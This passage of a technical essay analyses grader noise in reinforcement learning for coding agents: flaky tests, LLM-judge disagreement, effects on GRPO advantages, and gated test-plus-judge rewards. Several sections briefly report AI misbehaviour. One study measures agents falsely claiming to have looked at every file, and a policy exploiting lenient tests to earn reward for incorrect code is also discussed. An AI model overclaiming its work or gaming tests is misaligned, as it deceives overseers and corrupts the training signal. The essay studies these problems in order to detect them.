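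This removed 166 SWE-Gym tasks (6.8%) and 9.4% of the candidates from SWE-rebench, another collection of coding tasks. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order of items in an unordered set, Python's randomized hashing or the local time zone. Li, Wang and colleagues also served every package from a frozen mirror and replayed recorded responses to web requests. Some noise remained, for example in tests that depend on the order in which the system lists files.

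Running a task's tests three times misses many flaky tasks, just as calling a judge three times misses many unstable verdicts. If a task's reference solution fails 1% of the time, three runs have a 97% chance of giving the same result. Gruber and colleagues estimated that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky.

The rule for keeping tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Ding and colleagues mention a Prime Intellect training pipeline that retries failed runs of the reference solution up to ten times. If one pass is enough to keep a task, the pipeline will almost always keep a task whose reference solution fails half the time.

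Screening on one machine may also miss tests that are flaky on another. Leal and colleagues reran 137 Python tests that Gruber and colleagues had found flaky, each 100 times normally and up to 100 times under artificial load. Only 62 were flaky again. Of the other 75, 61 passed every run, 13 had too many interrupted runs to judge, and one always failed. But Leal and colleagues ran each test by itself, which may have removed interactions with other tests that had caused some of the original failures. It is safest to screen tasks on the machines that will run them in training, and to log pass rates so that later problems show up.

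Failures of the grading system need a separate rule. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, excludes these failures and counts them separately, but it scores a missing or empty patch as zero because excluding it would reward a model for giving up. The same rule works for training and matches the earlier advice on unreadable judge verdicts.

### Tests and judges on one measure

Pair disagreement works for tests as well as judges. For an item that passes with probability $p$, it is $2p(1-p)$, and three runs give mixed results with probability

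$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

Pair disagreement is therefore two-thirds of the share of items with mixed results in three runs. For the 1,929 evaluations, this gives

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{1929} \approx 0.07\%$$

The same conversion gives about 4.5% for the SWE-Gym tasks before screening and 6.3% for SWE-rebench. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because Li, Wang and colleagues shuffled the tests and changed the seeds.

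Ding and colleagues also reran accepted patches for Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Of 146 patches that had passed three initial runs, two each failed one of three further runs with the network blocked. The same crash also occurred with a reference solution under the normal setup, so blocking the network can't fully explain it. These results imply a pair disagreement of about 0.9%.

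In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents admitted it when they had not looked at every file they were asked to cover. It judged each of 774 agent runs eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs. On average, 2.3% of a run's verdicts were in the minority, so two verdicts on the same run would disagree roughly 3% to 4% of the time.

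| Grader | Runs per item | Pair disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests, SWE-bench Verified (Ding and colleagues) | 3 | 0.07% |
| Tests, SWE-bench Pro, Go tasks (Ding and colleagues) | 3 | About 0.9% |
| Tests, SWE-Gym before screening (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 3 | About 4.5% |
| Tests, SWE-rebench before screening (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 3 | About 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard (Ayyagari) | 10 | 0.13% |
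| gpt-oss-20b on rubric items (Xie and colleagues) | 10 | About 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on agents' reports (*Quantifying Overclaiming*) | 8 | 3–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard (Ayyagari) | 10 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2 (Ayyagari) | 10 | 9.7% |

Repeated runs of most judges disagree far more often than repeated runs of the tests on checked tasks. *TenetBench* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) fits this pattern, reporting that three identical runs of its judge disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs.

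The 0.07% figure is favourable to tests because human reviewers had already checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The 1,929 evaluations also cover only 200 tasks from three projects. Even if the evaluations were independent, Ding and colleagues' upper confidence limit would allow mixed results on up to 0.33% of them, or a pair disagreement of 0.22%. That is above Haiku's 0.13%, so the data don't show that tests are steadier than the steadiest judge. Haiku's figure may also be too low, because Ayyagari did not rule out stored replies.

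One reward can also depend on many judge verdicts. Suppose a grader scores a group of eight rollouts twice and its errors are independent. With a pair disagreement of 0.07%, at least one of the eight test verdicts would change in about 0.6% of groups. At Haiku's rate, the share of groups with a changed verdict would be 1% with one verdict per rollout and 7% with seven criteria per rollout, compared with 62% for the rubric judge of Xie and colleagues.

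### Where the noise falls

Flakiness usually comes from a particular test, so it affects only a few tasks, and a team can look for it before the policy has written any code by running the reference solution repeatedly. The main exception is when the policy's own code is unpredictable, for example because it uses random numbers without a seed. Running the reference solution can't reveal that.

How much a judge's verdicts vary between runs depends on the output as well as the criterion. For the earlier criterion about explaining a drug's risks clearly, most rollouts early in training don't mention the risks, and the judge fails them every time. Later, the policy learns to list the risks in technical language, and the judge's verdicts start to vary. Testing the criterion only on early rollouts would have made it look stable. A team can drop criteria that are vague from the start, but it has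 to regrade samples of new rollouts throughout training to find those that become unstable later.

The two kinds of noise also affect a GRPO group differently. A flaky test runs separately for each rollout, so in a group of eight correct solutions it may fail one and pass the other seven, which gives the failed rollout an advantage of −2.65. A broken environment that fails all eight gives them equal rewards, so all the advantages are zero. The group is wasted, but the policy isn't penalized for a correct solution.

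Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this difference on simple Python problems with three tests each. They reversed 10% of test results in four patterns, then evaluated the trained policies with the correct tests. The table gives the average validation reward at the end of training.

| What the noise reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
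| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that the whole group shared did less damage than errors in individual rollouts or test results. The differences are small, and most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs. Still, the mathematics explains the pattern. Reversing every result in a group changes each reward from $r$ to $1 - r$, which exactly reverses the advantages. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

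$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A$$

At 10% noise, the policy still gets 80% of the correct signal on average. Reversing the results for one rollout distorts the other rollouts' advantages too. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their experiment doesn't cover a test that is wrong in the same way throughout training.

In another experiment, a judge that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass replaced the test runner. The best checkpoint scored 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. The untrained model scored 0.487. Each judge had only one training run, but the gap between the smaller judge and the test runner is much larger than any of the differences between noise patterns. The experiment can't show how much of that gap came from random rather than consistent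 errors.

### Faults that repeated runs don't reveal

Repeated runs expose flaky tests, whose results change from run to run, but not faults that give the same wrong result every time. Three runs of the Django patches on either machine would have given consistent results, even though the two machines always disagreed. As with a judge, detecting drift requires regrading old outputs after every change, in this case to the image, packages or hardware.

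Tests can also consistently reject correct work. Ding and colleagues selected Go tasks whose reference solutions change the project's package versions. Some training systems block the network and supply only the packages that the reference solution needs. With this setup, the reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of the 15 other accepted patches failed all three runs. On one task, patches from three models each used a version of a library that the reference solution did not need, so the package was missing. All six patches passed every run once Ding and colleagues supplied the packages those patches needed.

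A reward of 0 would teach the policy to avoid a correct approach. Running several different accepted solutions would catch the mistake, but a flakiness screen or a check of the reference solution would not. The 6-in-15 rate comes from tasks chosen to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Other tests are too strict for different reasons. Ding and colleagues report that OpenAI estimates about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, including some whose tests reject working solutions.

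Tests that are too lenient are just as repeatable. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites research that found incorrect patches among those that SWE-bench's tests accept. A policy that finds such a gap in the tests would earn the full reward for wrong code every time.

Judges have the same limitation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested judges on student essays, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". But a developer can read and correct a faulty test, while a judge's bias may be spread over many kinds of output.

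A judge can help find faulty tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses one to check whether a task's instructions are clear and whether its tests match them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the policy never solved, so a zero pass rate is an easy warning sign to check. Comparing the tests with the instructions was harder for the judge than rating the instructions' clarity, because it had to work out from the source code what the tests cover. Since the check happens before training, a team can repeat it or have a person review uncertain cases without slowing the run.

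### Graders that combine tests and a judge

Some rewards need both kinds of grader. Tests can show that a patch fixes a bug, but not that its code is readable or that the agent described its work honestly. One way to combine them is to let the tests gate the reward, so that the judge's score counts only if the tests pass:

$$r = c\,(0.5 + 0.5s)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if not, and $s$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1. A rollout that fails the tests gets 0 whatever the value of $s$, so the team doesn't run the judge on it.

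The gate limits the effect of judge noise only when some rollouts in the group fail. Suppose the judge's run-to-run standard deviation is 0.07, which becomes 0.035 in the reward. If four of eight rollouts pass with a typical judge score of 0.6, the group's rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.4, and judge noise moves a passing rollout's normalized advantage by about 0.09. If all eight pass and their true judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise moves the normalized advantages by about 0.8. Judge noise therefore matters more as the policy gets better at passing the tests. A flaky test also does more harm in a gate, because a wrong failure removes the judge's score along with the reward for passing.

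When Chambon and colleagues combined correctness with speed, simply rewarding shorter running times improved their speed-based measure by 15% but lowered the share of correct programs by 2% to 4%. Their test environments therefore report correctness separately, so that the reward can be gated to give credit for speed only to correct programs. A judge's score for style or clarity could cause the same trade-off if the reward simply added it to the test result.

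*CODESKILL* (2026) uses both tests and a judge in training, but as separate rewards instead of a gate of this kind. It trains a model to write skills, which are reusable guidance for a coding agent. One reward measures how much a skill improves the agent's test score over its average in four runs without the skill. The other is the share of yes-or-no rubric questions a judge answers yes to. Four runs give only a rough baseline, but its error is the same for every skill written for that task, so a group-relative method would cancel it. Noise in the run with the skill would remain.

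*Quantifying Overclaiming* shows how a fixed rule can reduce the number of judge calls, although the paper evaluates agents instead of training them. A program first checks whether an agent opened every file and, if so, settles the case without a judge. The judge grades only the 774 runs in which the agent skipped some files. Its eight verdicts on a run differed mostly over whether the report made an explicit false claim or was merely misleading. Choosing one of the eight at random for each run changed the study's main rates by less than a percentage point, but a training reward would still depend on the individual verdicts. Repeating the grading for only these runs would take far fewer judge calls than repeating it for every run, because the program has already settled the clear cases.
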